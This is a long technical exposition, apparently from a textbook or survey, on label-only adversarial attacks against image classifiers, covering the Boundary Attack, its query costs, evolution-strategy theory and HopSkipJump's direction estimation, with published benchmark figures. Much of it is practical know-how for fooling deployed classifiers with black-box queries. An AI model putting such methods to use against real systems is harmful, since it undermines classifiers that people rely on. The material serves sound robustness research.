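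The paper describes the two minima as similar in distance and counts the result as evidence that the starting point matters little. That is fair for most purposes, since both perturbations are far too faint to see. But the farther minimum is about one and a half times as far away as the nearer one, and half of the runs ended there, so an attacker who wants the best estimate of r* should repeat the attack. If each run had an even chance of reaching the nearer minimum, at least one of four runs would reach it about 94% of the time.

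One image can't show how common such traps are. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) points out that a random walk of this kind has no guarantee of convergence. The table of scores above is the evidence that it usually reaches a good result.

### What the attack costs

The Boundary Attack has little information to work with, so it needs a very large number of queries. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-50 by counting forward passes, in which the network labels an image, and backward passes, in which it computes a gradient. Averaged over 20 images, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed no backward passes but about 1.2 million forward passes, or roughly eight queries for every value in the image.

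Most of that effort goes into the final part of the attack. In one untargeted example, Brendel and colleagues recorded the score as the image changed from static into a near copy of the original. The last column of the table converts their scores into a typical change per value.

| Queries so far | Score | Typical change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^−1 | 95 |
| 80 | 5.6 × 10^−2 | 60 |
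| 1,053 | 8.0 × 10^−3 | 23 |
| 1,828 | 5.6 × 10^−4 | 6 |
| 5,601 | 7.7 × 10^−5 | 2.2 |
| 42,213 | 6.1 × 10^−6 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 1.2 × 10^−6 | 0.3 |

The first 5,601 queries made the perturbation about 43 times shorter, and the next 195,000 made it only another 8 times shorter. An attacker who wants a change that people are unlikely to notice can stop after several thousand queries, but a researcher who wants to estimate r* needs the whole run.

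Targeted attacks take longer to reach the same point. In the run that started from a dalmatian, after about 10,000 queries the image clearly showed a tiger cat to people, with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a dalmatian. The run continued to 416,094 queries.

That example may have been fairly easy. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, ran targeted attacks against an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 15,000 queries per image. They counted a run as successful once the L2 distance fell below 25.89, a typical change of about 13 brightness steps per value, which is not especially strict. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 3% of the images within 1,000 queries, 25% within 10,000 and 33% within 15,000. The two results are compatible, because a person can recognise a cat through a good deal of noise, but they suggest that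 10,000 queries are often too few for a targeted attack on a large image.

The Boundary Attack was nevertheless the best of the existing label-only methods in that comparison. With the same 15,000 queries, a surrogate-model attack succeeded on 9% of the images, and two other query-based attacks succeeded on 7% and 0%. Brunner and colleagues raised the Boundary Attack's success rate to 85% by keeping the same walk but replacing the uniform random directions with ones they had reason to think more promising.

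Later researchers have tried to improve on the original attack. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) lists it among the earliest methods of its kind and notes its low query efficiency. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls it pioneering but attributes its extremely low efficiency to its blind search. This criticism is fair, because each failed proposal reveals a direction that leads back to the correct label, yet the attacker discards that direction and uses the failure only to adjust the step sizes. Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested that later versions could choose proposals based on which recent ones had succeeded and which had failed.

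## Why keeping accepted steps compounds

The Boundary Attack discards its failed proposals but starts each new proposal from its last success. A puzzle with 100 switches shows how much this helps. Each switch has two positions, one of them right, so a player who resets all the switches at random has a chance of about 1 in 10^30 of getting them all right. Suppose the player instead flips one randomly chosen switch at a time, keeping the flip if a light shows that it increased the number of right switches and undoing it otherwise. Starting with half of the switches wrong, the player needs about 450 flips on average to get them all right.

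Each flip is still a blind guess, but it has to get only one switch right, and the player keeps every correct flip. The total number of guesses needed is therefore the sum of those needed for each switch, whereas a single random reset has to get every switch right at once, so the probabilities multiply.

Computer scientists call this puzzle OneMax. In a related puzzle, Needle, the light comes on only when every switch is right. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys what any search method can achieve on such problems. For Needle, no strategy beats trying the combinations in random order without repeats, which takes about half of all the combinations on average. Keeping switch positions from a failed attempt doesn't help, because the failure shows only that one combination is wrong.

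An attacker's chances therefore depend on whether a classifier's decisions work more like the light in OneMax or the light in Needle. For continuous inputs, such as images, the closest theory comes from evolution strategies.

### The (1+1) evolution strategy

The simplest evolution strategy has one parent and one offspring, hence the name (1+1). To minimise a function f of d values, it adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each value of the current point. It then evaluates f at the new point and keeps the better of the two points. After a success it multiplies σ by a factor α greater than 1, and after a failure by α^(−1/4). Four failures cancel one success, so σ settles where about one proposal in five succeeds.

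This is the one-fifth success rule. Auger and Hansen (2013), in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*, describe it as a compromise between the success rates that suit two test functions. On the sphere function, where f is the squared distance to the optimum, the search is fastest at a success rate of about 0.27 when the dimension d is large. On the corridor function, f falls steadily along one axis but is infinite outside a narrow passage, so every step that leaves the passage fails, and a lower success rate works better.

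The compromise costs little on the sphere. Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018), in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*, show that for large d, a proposal reduces the distance by a fraction of at least ρ/d with probability

Φ(−ρ/s − s/2),

where s is σ × d divided by the current distance, and Φ is again the standard normal probability. Adding up the possible gains gives an average reduction of at most 0.202/d per evaluation, at a success rate of 0.27. At a success rate of one in five the average is 0.188/d, only 7% less.

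Progress compounds because each evaluation removes, on average, the same percentage of the remaining distance to the optimum. With 150,528 values and the best step size, the distance halves about every 515,000 evaluations, however far the search is from the optimum.

Akimoto and colleagues also proved a result for finite d. With the one-fifth rule on the sphere function, the expected number of evaluations is of order

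d × log(initial distance / final distance).

The limit on speed comes from comparing the strategy with a stronger searcher, which draws a random direction and then moves the best length along it. Even this searcher reduces the logarithm of the distance by at most 1/d per step on average, so the distance typically shrinks by a factor no better than exp(−1/d). The limit depends on the dimension d because, as before, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that would reduce the distance most.

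Their proof also can't rely on average progress alone, because the average can come from rare, large gains. Suppose a search gains 1/p with probability p at each step and otherwise gains nothing. It gains 1 per step on average, but it waits about 1/p steps for its first gain, and p can be arbitrarily small. Akimoto and colleagues therefore limit how much progress they count from any single step. One-shot sampling is an extreme case of this problem, since all of its progress has to come from one very improbable draw. The evolution strategy finishes in reasonable time because its gains are small and frequent.

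The sphere is an easy landscape, and most functions are steeper in some directions than others. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2021) studied quadratic bowls of any shape in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation*. They guarantee an average reduction per evaluation of order L/Tr(H), where L is the smallest curvature and Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along all axes. On the sphere this ratio is 1/d. If half of the axes are 100 times as curved as the others, it is about 50 times smaller. The guarantee becomes 100 times weaker if a single axis is 100 times flatter than the rest, although a single very steep axis among 150,528 hardly changes it.

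*Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES* (Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to non-quadratic functions whose curvature near the optimum stays between L and a larger number U. The guaranteed reduction is then of order L/(dU) when d is large, and exp(−1/d) is still the best possible factor. In experiments on quadratic bowls with up to 10,000 dimensions, the measured rate was roughly within a factor of ten of L/Tr(H). The strategy doesn't require knowing L or U in advance.

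### Where the Boundary Attack differs

An evolution strategy must evaluate f to tell whether a proposal is an improvement. In the Boundary Attack, every proposal is closer to the source input by design, so the attack queries the classifier only to check the label. In effect, it minimises a function that equals the distance for successful inputs and is infinite for all others. This function resembles the corridor function, with the decision boundary as the wall.

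The two methods also gain different amounts from a success. The evolution strategy keeps the whole improvement, whatever its size. The Boundary Attack gains only the fraction ε chosen beforehand, and the attacker doesn't learn whether a larger step would also have succeeded.

Under the one-fifth rule, a single comparison determines whether the whole step succeeds, whereas in the Boundary Attack, Brendel and colleagues test the sideways part separately and aim for about 50% of those tests to succeed. Many successful sideways steps leave no room to move inwards, so the one-fifth rule's lower target doesn't mean the Boundary Attack is set up badly.

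The theorems about evolution strategies don't cover the Boundary Attack, but if the boundary is flat, the attack's progress follows the same formula as progress on the sphere.

### Progress along a flat boundary

This idealised calculation assumes a flat boundary, small steps and a large d. Let R be the distance from the source input to the current image, in units of the minimum distance r*. The nearest point on the boundary is then at distance 1, and the current image lies on the boundary at distance R. The attacker draws a sideways step of length δ × R.

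The step helps only through its component along the perpendicular to the boundary. Because the step is at right angles to the line back to the source input, it can use only part of that perpendicular, a share of √(1 − 1/R²). A random step in d dimensions has a component of about g/√d of its length along any given direction, where g is a standard normal number. The image therefore moves beyond the boundary by

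δ × R × √(1 − 1/R²) × g/√d = δ × g × √(R² − 1)/√d.

The attacker then slides the image back to distance R, which shrinks all its coordinates, measured from the source input, by a fraction of about δ²/2. The boundary is at distance 1, so this takes the image back towards it by δ²/2. What remains is the room for an inward step:

room = δ × g × √(R² − 1)/√d − δ²/2.

The first term depends on chance, while the second is a loss on every step. A larger δ increases the possible gain in proportion to δ but the loss in proportion to δ², so an intermediate size works best.

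Suppose the attacker fixes the inward step ε in advance and sends one query for the complete proposal. The query succeeds if the room is at least ε. With s = δ√d/√(R² − 1) and ρ = εd/(R² − 1), the probability of this is Φ(−ρ/s − s/2), exactly the expression for the sphere function. For a given ρ, the best s is √(2ρ). That leaves ρ × Φ(−√(2ρ)) to maximise, and the maximum is 0.083, at ρ = 0.71. At that point the classifier accepts 11.7% of proposals, or roughly one in nine. The average relative reduction in R is then about

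0.083 × (R² − 1)/d per query.

For a 224 by 224 colour image at R = 2, the best proposal moves sideways by 0.53% of the distance and inward by 0.0014%.

Treating the average as a smooth decline gives a simple result. The quantity 1 − 1/R² shrinks by the same percentage with every query, so for an attack that starts far away,

1 − 1/R² ≈ exp(−0.166 × T/d)

after T queries. With d = 150,528, the attacker reaches R = 2 after about 260,000 queries and R = 1.1 after about 1.6 million. The small-step assumption is poor when R is above 100 or so, but the formula assigns only about 90 queries to that stage, so even a large error there would barely affect the totals.

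While R is still large, the formula simplifies to R ≈ √d/√(0.166 × T). This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, √d/√(2 ln N), with T/12 in place of ln N. To halve the distance, an attacker who keeps accepted steps needs four times as many queries, while one who draws independent directions needs N⁴ draws instead of N.

The constant 0.083 slightly underestimates the walk's progress because it is calculated as if every proposal starts exactly on the boundary. An accepted proposal usually ends a little beyond the boundary, which gives the next one some margin. An attacker who used all of this margin would gain at most 0.202 × (R² − 1)/d per query, where 0.202 is the constant from the sphere function. The query counts could therefore be up to 2.4 times too high for a flat boundary. The real attack also uses queries that the calculation leaves out, such as the second query for the inward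 step and those made with badly chosen step sizes.

The untargeted run that Brendel and colleagues recorded offers a rough check of the formula. The perturbation became 3.6 times shorter between 5,601 and 42,213 queries, and another 2.3 times shorter by 200,667 queries. For a 224 by 224 image, the formula gives factors of 2.7 and 2.1. It fits the start of the run badly, probably because a flat boundary is a poor description of the region so far from the source input. Between 1,053 and 1,828 queries, the perturbation became almost four times shorter, while the formula gives a factor of only 1.3. The average of 1.2 million forward passes on ResNet-50 is also about the number the formula gives for coming within 20% of r*. These comparisons suggest that the formula gets the scale of the number of queries right.

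### Equal budgets, counted in bits

A million sequential queries bring the attacker to an R of about 1.2, while the best of a million independent directions is still at about 80. Comparing these distances understates the sequential attacker's advantage, because the last stretch is by far the hardest to cover by chance.

A fairer measure is how rare each result would be in a single random draw. If one random direction in 2^b does at least as well, the result represents b bits of selection. The best of a million draws is a one-in-a-million result, or about 20 bits. The share of all directions that meet a flat boundary within distance R is roughly (1 − 1/R²)^(d/2), which puts the result of a million sequential queries at about 120,000 bits. An attacker drawing independent directions would need around 10^36,000 draws to match it.

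When we substitute the formula for the walk into this expression, the dimension cancels, so each query adds about 0.12 bits of selection regardless of how many values the image has or how far the attack has come. High dimension slows the attack only because the attacker needs more bits to get equally close.

The table shows the calculation for a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Distance reached | Sequential queries | Bits of selection |
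|---|---|---|
| 10 r* | 9,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 r* | 37,000 | 4,400 |
| 2 r* | 260,000 | 31,000 |
| 1.5 r* | 530,000 | 64,000 |
| 1.2 r* | 1.1 million | 130,000 |
| 1.1 r* | 1.6 million | 190,000 |
| 1.01 r* | 3.6 million | 430,000 |

The gap between the two methods follows from how many different outcomes each can produce. Suppose a share p of directions is good enough, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker draws N directions without regard to the answers and keeps one. The chance that at least one is good enough is at most N × p, so N draws raise the chance of success over a single draw by at most a factor of N, or log₂ N bits.

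In a sequential search, each answer decides what the attacker tries next. Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of possible continuations, so T answers can lead to at most 2^T final images. The chance that the search ends in a good one is at most 2^T × p, so T answers can supply up to T bits. The limit also holds when proposals are random, because the attacker could write down all the random numbers before starting, and the count would hold for every such list.

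Doerr gives the general version, in which a query with k possible answers provides at most log₂ k bits. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) applies this to searchers that hold one solution at a time and can only keep it or replace it with a new one. With n switches, such a searcher needs at least n − 1 queries on average. For 100 switches that is 99, so the player who needed 450 random flips used less than five times the minimum for this kind of search.

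If the boundary is flat and could face any direction, the last column of the table is therefore also approximately the minimum number of queries any label-only method needs to reach each distance. The walk needs about eight times as many. An answer that is "yes" one time in nine carries about half a bit of information, and the walk uses less than a quarter of that to shorten the distance. The rest is information about the boundary's orientation, which the attacker discards before drawing the next proposal. A faster method has to use more of this information or start with some knowledge of where the boundary is likely to be.

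Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved a similar limit for minimising a function by asking which of two points has the lower value. After T such comparisons, the expected error in the worst case is at least

c₁ × exp(−c₂ × T/d),

where c₁ and c₂ don't depend on T or d. The error here is the amount by which the function's value exceeds its minimum. The theorem assumes that the function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction, and that its gradient doesn't change too abruptly. It also requires at least eight dimensions, a sufficiently large T, and comparisons that are right with a fixed probability above one half. Since the bound already holds for these well-behaved functions, it also holds for any larger class that includes them.

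Their proof places the possible minima on a grid and shows that too few answers cannot identify the right one. If the comparisons are never wrong, the explicit constant in the proof gives no limit, but counting the possible outcomes does. Halving the permitted error in every value multiplies the number of positions to tell apart by 2^d, which requires at least d more yes-or-no answers. Jamieson and colleagues also describe a method that comes fairly close to the bound. It picks one value at random, finds the best setting for it by repeated comparisons, then moves on to another. Its error falls roughly as exp(−c√(T/d)), apart from logarithmic factors.

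On a flat boundary, the attacker's problem is strongly convex, because the squared distance to the source input grows with the square of the distance along the boundary from the point nearest the source. Strong convexity isn't guaranteed for a real network, and without it the number of queries can grow faster than d. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves that, for convex functions that may have sharp creases and flat stretches, a deterministic method can need on the order of d²/log d queries to reach an error proportional to 1/√d, even if every query returns the function's exact value. For a 224 by 224 image, d² is about 23 billion. Sequential search therefore doesn't guarantee a number of queries proportional to d unless the problem is also well behaved.

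### When progress fails to build up

Everything so far relies on a chain of successes leading from the starting image to a much closer one. Needle has no such chain, and neither does Lowd and Meek's example of a classifier that accepts exactly two inputs. In both cases, an attacker can't do better than guess. Image classifiers are easier to attack because the region of wrong labels usually extends without a break from random static almost to the source input.

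The region may also consist of separate pieces. Suppose the best adversarial images fill a ball whose centre is two radii away from the current image. In three dimensions, about one random direction in 15 points at the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the chance is below 1 in 10^900, even if the attacker knows the right step length. In practice, the walk will never cross such a gap. It will find the best point of the piece it started in, and the classifier's answers won't show that another piece exists.

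Local minima have a similar effect within a single connected region. The ten runs on one image, which ended at two different minima, are a mild example. Repeating the attack helps, but this is best-of-N sampling over whole runs, so the benefit again grows slowly. If one run in a million reached the best minimum, the attacker would need about a million runs to find it.

Sharp corners can stop a search at a point that isn't a local minimum. On a smooth slope, nearly half of sufficiently small steps are improvements, so a strategy that keeps failing can recover by shrinking its steps. At the crest of a sharp ridge, the share of improving directions may stay low at every scale. The one-fifth rule then keeps shrinking σ, and the search can stall. Glasmachers (2017) proved in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* that such premature convergence has a positive probability whenever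 the function has a non-optimal critical point, in his extended sense of "critical point".

The Boundary Attack could meet the same problem in a targeted attack if the target label's region narrows to a wedge between other labels. If the wedge is 36 degrees wide, only about a tenth of small random steps from the edge where its two sides meet stay inside, however small the steps are. An attacker aiming for a 50% success rate would keep reducing δ without ever reaching that rate.

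Finally, the answers have to depend on the direction of the step. Deep inside the region of wrong labels, every small step succeeds whatever its direction, but this does little harm because the attack still moves closer with each query. Steps that are too large do more damage because almost all of them fail. At R = 2 on a 224 by 224 image, a sideways step of 10% of the distance stays on the wrong-label side of a flat boundary only about once in 10^29 draws, even with no inward step. At the best size, about half a per cent, more than a quarter of the sideways steps succeed. Glasmachers notes that an evolution strategy without step-size adaptation can be as slow as pure random search. Keeping successful steps therefore helps only if the attacker makes the steps small enough for some to succeed. If the classifier's answers are partly random, even those successes are unreliable.

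## HopSkipJump: estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

Chen and colleagues say the Boundary Attack is inefficient partly because it discards failed proposals. Their attack, HopSkipJump, tries many tiny random steps from a single point on the boundary and uses both the failures and the successes to estimate a good direction. It then takes one much larger step in that direction.

### The three stages of an iteration

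In the version for L2 distance, iteration number t has three stages:

1. The attacker has an adversarial image and searches the line between it and the source input for the boundary, halving the interval until it is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line. The attacker keeps the adversarial end of the interval. Call this image x and its distance from the source input D.
2. The attacker draws B random directions, submits x plus a tiny step in each of them, and combines the B answers into one estimated direction, v. These tiny steps are called probes, and each costs one query.
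3. The attacker tries a step of length D/√t along v. If the new image isn't adversarial, the attacker halves the step and tries again until it is.

The next search brings the image back to the boundary, usually at a point closer to the source input. The attack ends with a final search.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, each search takes about 26 queries. The batch size, B, starts at 100 and grows with the square root of t, reaching 200 in the fourth iteration and 1,000 in the hundredth. Nearly all the queries therefore go into estimating directions, and the attack makes few moves. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) reports 42 iterations in 20,000 queries. The probes in a batch don't depend on one another, so the attacker can run them in parallel to save time, though not queries.

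In the experiments, untargeted attacks start from a blend of the source input and random noise, with the share of noise rising until the classifier gives a wrong label. Targeted attacks start from a randomly chosen image that has the target label. (The paper's summary of the algorithm gives these two starting points the other way round.)

### Why averaging the answers works

The basic estimate is

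(1/B) × [φ(x + δu₁)u₁ + φ(x + δu₂)u₂ + … + φ(x + δu_B)u_B],

where u₁ to u_B are the random directions, each of length 1, and δ is the length of a probe. In other words, the attacker adds up the directions that stayed adversarial (φ = +1), subtracts those that didn't (φ = −1), and divides by B.

The result points roughly along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each probe has a part along the normal and a part parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat nearby, only the part along the normal affects the answer. Multiplying each probe by its answer leaves those that lean towards the adversarial side unchanged (+1) and reverses the rest (−1), so every probe then leans towards the adversarial side and the parts along the normal add up. The parallel parts still point in random directions, so they largely cancel.

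The two-value classifier from the worked example of the Boundary Attack gives a wrong label whenever the second value is at least 3, so its normal is (0, 1). Suppose the attacker sends four probes from the boundary point (4, 3):

| Direction | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | Adversarial | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.60, −0.80) | Not adversarial | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.96, 0.28) | Adversarial | (−0.96, 0.28) |
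| (0.28, −0.96) | Not adversarial | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The average is (−0.26, 0.66), about 21 degrees from the true normal. The two failures contributed more to the average than the two successes because they happened to point more directly away from the adversarial side than the successes pointed toward it.

Signal-processing researchers use the same principle when they reconstruct a signal from the signs of random measurements. *One-bit compressed sensing with partial Gaussian circulant matrices* (2017) notes that such signs can reveal a signal's direction but not its size. An attacker doesn't need the size, because HopSkipJump sets its step length separately.

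### How accurate the estimate is

In high dimensions the parallel parts are a much bigger problem. A random direction of length 1 has a part along the normal of about √(2/(πd)) on average, ignoring its sign. The averaging preserves this part. The rest of each probe has a length of almost 1, and averaging B such vectors in random directions leaves a remainder of about 1/√B. When B is far below d, the remainder dominates, and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal is about

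√(2B/(πd)).

The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives a formula that also covers larger batches. For a flat boundary and a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the formula gives a cosine of about 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

| Probes | Cosine for d = 3,072 | Cosine for d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
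| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

HopSkipJump's first batch of 100 probes therefore gives an estimate about 82 degrees from the normal on a CIFAR-10 image and about 89 degrees on a 224 by 224 image. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same cosine for the larger image, 0.02, from a slightly different analysis in which the probes are all at right angles to one another.

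### Why so weak an estimate still helps

A cosine of 0.02 is still ten times that of a single random direction, even one the attacker has turned to point toward the adversarial side. The attacker also doesn't have to reach the nearest point in one move. Suppose the boundary is flat, and an attack on a 224 by 224 image has reached a distance of 10 r* by its ninth iteration. The batch then has 300 probes, the cosine is about 0.036, and the estimate is 88 degrees from the normal.

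The step is a third of the current distance, or 3.33 r*. Almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary, but it also moves the image 0.12 r* past the boundary. The sideways movement lengthens the perturbation only from 10 r* to 10.55 r*, because it is nearly at right angles to the perturbation. The image is now 1.12 r* from the source input along the normal, while the boundary is at 1 r*, so the search can shrink the whole perturbation by a factor of 1.12, to 9.43 r*.

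The attacker has gained 5.7% from about 330 queries. The formula for the Boundary Attack's walk along a flat boundary gives about 1.8% for the same number of queries.

If the step length is right, the gain from one iteration grows with the square of the cosine, which is proportional to the number of probes. Doubling the batch doubles both the queries and the gain, so the batch size is fairly unimportant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by multiplying HopSkipJump's batch sizes by up to five. Each iteration made more progress, but the distance reached after a given number of queries hardly changed.

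The step length matters more. Chen and colleagues compared several rules for setting it on a CIFAR-10 network, and D/√t did best. Steps that shrank faster, or stayed at a fixed share of the distance, were slightly slower. Trying many lengths in each iteration used extra queries early on but caught up later. Steps of constant length did worse.

### How long the probes should be

The search leaves x slightly on the adversarial side of the boundary. If the probes are much shorter than the distance from x to the boundary, they all stay adversarial and the attacker learns nothing. If they are too long, the boundary may curve noticeably over their length.

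Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by d. A probe's component along the normal is typically smaller than δ by a factor of √d, so it is d^(−3/2) times the current distance. This equals the search's tolerance, so a typical probe can cross even the largest gap the search leaves.

In their tests of five probe lengths, from a hundredth of this length to a hundred times it, this length gave the highest average cosine. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that they could lengthen the probes by several orders of magnitude without making the attack noticeably worse, as long as they relaxed the search tolerance in proportion. The ratio of probe length to tolerance therefore seems to matter more than probe length itself. Long probes may be harmless because boundaries curve little in random directions.

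Even with a good probe length, the answers can be lopsided. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the mean answer, φ̄, from each answer before averaging:

(1/(B − 1)) × [(φ₁ − φ̄)u₁ + … + (φ_B − φ̄)u_B],

where φ₁ to φ_B are the B answers. Suppose 90 of 100 probes stay adversarial. The mean answer is then 0.8, so each success gets a weight of 0.2 and each failure a weight of −1.8. The ten failures are the more informative answers, and each now counts nine times as much as a success. On a flat boundary, answers this lopsided would reduce the cosine to 44% of its value for evenly split answers. Subtracting the mean brings it back to 73%.

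Chen and colleagues proved that the correction makes the estimate less noisy when the expected answer is far enough from zero. The threshold is on the order of 1/√B for B probes. With 100 probes, that is about 0.1, or a 55-to-45 split between the two answers.

### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove one result about the moves and another about the estimate. The first applies to an attacker who knows the true gradient of the margin S at every boundary point, which a decision-based attacker doesn't. It assumes two labels, a margin that varies smoothly, and a gradient that never vanishes on the boundary. The step length is D/t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal. Then, for some constant c,

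1 − r ≤ c × t^(q−1).

As t grows, r approaches 1, so the perturbation comes closer to meeting the boundary at a right angle. A point where it does so is called stationary. The nearest adversarial point is stationary, but so is any other local minimum, and a point where the boundary bulges away from the source input can be stationary too. The attack uses q = 1/2, just outside the range the theorem covers.

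The second result concerns the average of the estimate over all possible random draws. The cosine between this average and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient at x and L limits how quickly the gradient can change nearby. As δ goes to zero, the bound approaches 1, so the estimate is unbiased in direction. The factor d² is why the probes have to become shorter as the dimension grows. But this says nothing about how close one batch comes. An estimate can be unbiased and still be 89 degrees from the normal every time, provided the errors point in different directions.

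Neither theorem guarantees that HopSkipJump finds the nearest adversarial point. Rahmati and colleagues proved that GeoDA, a related attack that also estimates the normal, converges to the minimum distance if the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than r*. Their proof assumes unlimited queries for each estimate, so it doesn't cover a real attack either.

### How it compared with earlier attacks

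Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with the Opt attack, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest. They used 1,000 correctly classified images for each of the smaller datasets and 100 for ImageNet. The table gives median L2 distances, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The networks are a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

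| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
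| MNIST, untargeted | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |

HopSkipJump had the smallest median distance in every row. In the untargeted ImageNet test, a distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about six brightness steps per value, and 0.84 to about half a step. In the last MNIST row, HopSkipJump's lead over the Boundary Attack is almost gone. An MNIST image has only 784 values, so 20,000 queries come to about 25 per value, and both attacks have probably got about as close to the original image as they can.

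The middle row of the untargeted ImageNet test understates how well the Boundary Attack can perform. Its median distance barely changed between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, whereas in the untargeted run tabulated earlier, the distance had fallen to about 3.4 after 5,601 queries. That run used a single image, perhaps an easy one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the attack's settings also matter.

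Rahmati and colleagues repeated the untargeted comparison on ResNet-50 with 350 images. The Boundary Attack reached median distances of 47.92, 24.67 and 5.13 at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, and HopSkipJump reached 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85. These distances are mostly larger than those in the original comparison, but HopSkipJump's are again smaller than the Boundary Attack's, by a factor of about three at 1,000 and 20,000 queries.

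The advantage was even greater for L-infinity distance. The L-infinity version of HopSkipJump uses only the sign of each component of the estimated direction, so it moves every image value by the same amount, and its search limits the change to each value separately. After 20,000 queries in the untargeted ImageNet test, its median distance was 0.007, compared with 0.030 for the Boundary Attack and 0.248 for the Opt attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues designed only for L2 distance.

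Targeted attacks on large images remained difficult. After 20,000 queries, the median targeted perturbation on ImageNet was 13 times as long as the untargeted one, and the targeted attack was still improving at the 25,000-query limit. Chen and colleagues suggest that, besides the goal being harder, starting from an arbitrary image with the target label may lead the attack into a poor local minimum.

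They also compare HopSkipJump with the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump reached a similar distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack averaged a distance of 0.96, which untargeted HopSkipJump matched after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But the untargeted task is easier, and targeted HopSkipJump stayed far above that distance. DeepFool's untargeted score on ResNet-50, given earlier, corresponds to a distance of about 0.11. If the images were comparable, HopSkipJump's 0.84 was about eight times the distance a gradient attack could find.

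HopSkipJump performs similarly on newer networks with different designs. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports that the untargeted attack reaches a mean distance of 11.65 on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and 10.64 on a Swin Transformer after 10,000 queries. A few difficult images can raise a mean considerably, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the medians above.

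### A model without a gradient

Chen and colleagues also attacked a model to which their theorems don't apply. The model turns each pixel of a handwritten digit black or white, depending on whether it is above a threshold, and passes the result to a random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees. Slightly changing a pixel usually has no effect, so the model has no useful gradient. With the threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was 5 after 25,000.

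HopSkipJump can work on a classifier that first converts each pixel to black or white, because it needs only a normal to the decision boundary. Images that convert to the same black-and-white pattern get the same label, so the boundary consists of flat faces, and on each face a single pixel is exactly at the threshold. These faces have normals even though the model has no useful gradient. Their edges and corners may make the search harder.

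### Keeping improvements and learning from failures

On a perfectly flat boundary, HopSkipJump wouldn't need to keep any progress at all. The normal is the same everywhere, so the attacker could send all T probes from one boundary point, average the answers, and follow the estimated direction straight from the source input. A direction whose cosine with the normal is c meets the boundary at distance r*/c, so the attacker would reach

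r* × √(1 + πd/(2T)).

For a 224 by 224 image and a million probes, this is 1.11 r*. With best-of-N sampling, the best of a million directions is still at about 80 r*. The attacker can draw all the probes in advance and independently in both methods. The gap arises because best-of-N sampling must return one of the directions it drew, while HopSkipJump combines all the answers into a new direction that is far better than any it drew. Since the final image can depend on every answer, T probes can supply up to T bits of selection instead of log₂ T.

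Real boundaries curve, so a normal estimated far from the source input may be wrong closer to it. GeoDA did worse when Rahmati and colleagues put all its queries into a single iteration than when they spread them over several. Keeping the progress from each iteration helps because it moves the attacker to points where a new estimate is more relevant.

Repeated iterations with the best step lengths reach the same distance on a flat boundary as one large batch. We can therefore compare the formula with the one for the Boundary Attack's walk, again for a 224 by 224 image:

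| Distance reached | Queries, Boundary Attack | Probes, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 r* | 9,100 | 2,400 |
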